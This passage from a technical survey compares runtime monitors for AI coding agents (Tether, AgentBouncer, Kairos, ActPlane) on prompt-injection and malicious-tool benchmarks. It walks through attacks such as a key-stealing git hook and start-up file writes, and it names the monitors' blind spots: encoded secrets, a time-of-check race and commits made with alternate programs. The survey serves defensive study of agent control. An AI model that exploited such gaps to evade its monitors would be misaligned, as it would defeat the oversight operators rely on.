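| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto mode failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts, as expected of a check that reads only the command. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved an unrequested edit to a protected file, which a user might well want to know about.

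The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which excludes runs with background processes or database queries. A stricter policy can block both outright, but would also block their legitimate uses. The researchers count another 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other as requiring an understanding of content. For example, a malicious edit to a source file that the agent is allowed to change breaks no rule about where data may go.

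The results may also overstate how well the policy works, because the researchers refined it using traces from the benchmarks. The runs were recordings, so they don't show how many tasks a live agent would finish after a refusal. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for overhead but report that the tracing program slowed their experiments significantly.

### AgentBouncer: a model judges the unusual requests

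*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) also uses a model as a judge, but the model judges individual system calls instead of whole commands. In the paper's main example, an agent uses a tool that checks whether a code patch is valid. The tool does this correctly but also tries to delete a system file containing passwords for user groups. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion, the tool receives an ordinary permission error, and the agent finishes its task.

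AgentBouncer goes through up to four steps for each request:

1. It looks for an earlier decision by the model on exactly the same request in this run.
2. It consults a fixed profile of 60 permitted kinds of access, such as running standard system programs.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder that contains the file.
4. If none of these settles the matter, it asks the model.

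The model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request itself. It assesses whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. The less necessary the access seems, the more confident the model has to be that it is safe. For example, adding a line to the shell's start-up file is reasonable if the user asked to change the shell's settings, but suspicious if the user asked to edit a project's README.

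An average run without an attack involved 28,167 decisions, and the model made 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that without the profile and the stored answers, the model's decisions would have cost about $13 and taken 25.5 hours per task.

#### 340 attacks on bug-fixing tasks

The researchers combined 85 harmful goals with four attack methods: an instruction injected into the task, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, and a tampered code repository. The agent's assigned task was to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems.

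| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard: a model checks the initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama Guard: a model checks each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Drift: models compare tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews system events afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% |
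| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile, with no model | 0.0% | 8.2% |

There were 85 tasks, so differences of a few points in the last column may be due to chance. AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. AgentSentinel raised the time by 356%.

The fixed profile alone stopped every attack, but it didn't permit the agent to edit the project, so the agent could hardly do anything. The model therefore serves to permit legitimate work, but its mistakes let some attacks through. AgentBouncer refused something during 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of all harmless calls failed as a result, because many programs can continue after a single refusal. For example, when a program that lists files can't look up a username, it prints the user's number instead.

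Most of the 36 successful attacks only read a file that might have been sensitive, without misusing its contents. Attempts to write malicious code to the shell's start-up file were more worrying. Five of 20 succeeded, because the model was shown which file would change but not the new text. In two other cases, a stored answer was too broad. In one of them, the model had approved a whole system folder after a harmless read, and this approval later covered the attack.

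#### What AgentBouncer trusts

AgentBouncer depends on the kernel, the installed system programs, the agent's own software and the company that supplies the model. The judging model doesn't read tool results, but it does read the user's task and the agent's stated reasons, and injected text can influence either. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time when the injection was in the task and 7.1% with the other two methods. Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantee.

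AgentBouncer has the Linux kernel pause each system call and pass it to a separate process for a decision. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, this kernel feature is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy", because a program may be able to change its request after the check but before the kernel executes it. The separate process can avoid this by carrying out the request itself, but it is unclear whether AgentBouncer does so.

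### Kairos: holding effects until there is more evidence

Some harmful actions look ordinary when they happen. In the main example in *Kairos*, an agent setting up a code repository follows an online guide whose steps include installing a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone commits code. This hook steals a private key, but refusing all hooks would break legitimate set-ups, because many projects use them.

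Kairos can release an action, refuse it or defer the decision:

1. The agent writes the hook. The policy can't trace it to a trusted source, so Kairos keeps the file in a private copy of the working directory.
2. The agent carries on in this copy and commits some code, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the key to an outside server, and the policy refuses.
4. Kairos gives this evidence to a second model, which rejects the hook. Kairos discards the file, which never reached the real directory.

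Computer scientists call this speculative execution, because the agent works ahead on changes that Kairos may later throw away.

In Kairos, the agent runs in a small virtual machine with three connections to the outside: a channel for the working directory, a network proxy and a terminal. Kairos checks the files and requests that cross this boundary, whether they come from a tool call or a script the agent wrote. Kairos therefore works with closed-source agents and needs no changes to their software.

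#### Containment and permission

*Kairos* separates containment from the harder problem of deciding what to permit. If the host, the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, everything the agent does to the outside world has to pass the check, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The exception is traffic to the company that supplies the agent's model, which Kairos records and lets through, so the design assumes that company isn't working with the attacker. The second model can't break the containment, because it can release only actions the policy deferred, not ones it refused.

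To decide what to permit, the operator lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Kairos then compares text, and the destination of a request must match a value from a trusted source, except for differences in capitalisation and spacing. If the agent rewords an address, the match fails and Kairos defers the request, which is safe. But if the agent encodes a password before sending it, Kairos doesn't recognise the password and may release it. The design therefore depends on an injected agent not deliberately disguising data, and if the agent does, only the containment holds.

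#### Results on simulated tools

On AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the second model, the results were as follows:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent: limits on tool calls that a model derives from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% |
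| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When the researchers made Kairos refuse everything it would otherwise have deferred, the attack rate barely changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Deferring decisions therefore roughly doubled the number of tasks completed, with little or no loss of security on this benchmark.

Two harder benchmarks gave more mixed results. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to discover the next steps as it works, Kairos cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. On AutoDojo, where the attacker rewrites each injection after a failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded with Kairos, 7.7% with Progent and 52.4% with no defence. The attacks that still worked against Kairos exploited tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document. The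 second model mistook the attacker's text in the document for the user's instructions.

These benchmarks simulate their tools, so the tests didn't use the virtual machine. Instead, the researchers passed named tool calls and their arguments to the monitor and told it which tools were reversible. The results are good evidence that the policy and the second model work well together when every action is a named tool call, but they don't show how well Kairos would judge the files and web requests it would receive in a real deployment.

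In a separate test, the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which an agent's user wouldn't notice. Calls to the second model increased the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 17.7% without an attack and 33.6% with one.

### What a file or connection doesn't show

A kernel check can observe an action but not its purpose. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a kernel also has no record of who authorised a network connection. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares kernel checks to filtering network traffic by address, which can't detect a malicious database command inside a permitted connection.

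Someone therefore has to translate a company's rules into files, programs and connections. *ActPlane* examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules for agents. A monitor could check 83% of them by observing the system, but only about a quarter of those gave the exact commands or paths. For example, "Run the tests before committing" doesn't specify which program runs the tests. ActPlane has the agent fill in these details, since the agent has already read the project. ActPlane's kernel component prevents the agent from weakening rules already loaded.

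Even an exact rule can fail to block the action it was written to prevent. If the rule forbids commits by the standard Git program, an agent can make the same commit with a different program. The kernel can still observe that program's file writes and connections, but nothing identifies them as a commit.

Observing system calls can be fast. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and at most 8.4% when compiling a Linux kernel, which involves a great many system calls. Most of AgentBouncer's 79% overhead comes from asking a model what the unusual calls mean, so interpreting calls seems to take more time than observing them.

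The problem is worst with remote services. Suppose a company lets its agent contact its hosting provider to deploy new versions of a website. A request to deploy the site and a request to delete its database go to the same provider over an encrypted connection. The kernel can detect where the data is going but can't read the request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read it, but must be programmed to recognize the provider's commands to distinguish a deployment from a deletion.

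Tether's network rules check the destination and the sensitivity of the data, so they would permit the deletion if the request contained nothing sensitive. Kairos would probably release it too, without calling the second model, if the user's task had named the provider's address and no rule specifically forbade deletions. AgentBouncer would do better because its model receives the address and text of an ordinary web request, though it might still misjudge the deletion. PocketOS lost its database to a single valid request of this kind. For known remote services, it is easier to check a named tool with clear arguments and keep the credentials in a broker. A low-level monitor is more useful for the files and scripts that no such tool covers.

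### Blocking at once or committing later

The three systems would probably all stop the password theft in the `make build` example, but at different points. AgentBouncer would refuse the upload, or perhaps the reading of the password file, and keep the compiled program. Tether would refuse the upload and discard everything the command had written. The agent would then have to build the project again, but this may be safer, because a tampered dependency could have altered the compiled program too. Kairos could hold the upload and the new files while the agent continued working, then decide on both together.

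Blocking at once is simpler because the agent always works with real results and nothing has to be undone. But the monitor must decide with the evidence it has at that moment, which is why AgentBouncer struggled with the start-up file. Acting after the event is worse still. AgentSentinel stops a program after detecting something harmful, and in 24 of the 340 attacks the damage was already complete.

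A monitor can postpone a decision only if it can hide the effect from everyone except the agent:

| Effect | Can Kairos hold it? |
|---|---|
| Change a file in the working directory | Yes, in the private copy |
| Send a notice whose reply doesn't matter | Yes, while the agent continues with a stand-in reply |
| Fetch a web page | No, because the agent needs the page |
| Book a seat and use the confirmation number | Only until the agent needs the number |

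Kairos decides whether to allow a web page request before it leaves, which is sensible because the address itself can carry stolen data. For requests that change something, the prototype gives the agent a stand-in reply. Kairos must resolve the original request before the agent can send out anything based on that reply. GitHub's workflows hold every write until the agent has exited, so they suit only work that doesn't depend on the results of those writes.

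Tether has the same limit within a single command. A program that downloads a file needs the file before it can continue, so Tether has to decide about the request immediately. If the program breaks a rule a moment later, Tether can discard its file changes but can't recall a request that has already been sent.

Kairos can't restore the agent's memory to an earlier state either. When it rejects a held action, it tells the agent that the action didn't happen, but the agent may already have made plans that depend on it. On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate, while those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. The prototype can keep only one group of held actions open at a time, which often forces an early decision in long tasks.

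Holding an action could help when a person has to approve it, since the agent can keep working in its private copy while the reviewer decides. *Kairos* allows for a human in place of the second model, but the tests didn't include one. The reviewer may still lack the decisive evidence, because Kairos must settle every held action by the end of the task. If the agent in the repository example finishes without committing any code, the hook never runs, and the reviewer has to judge the hook from its text and origin.
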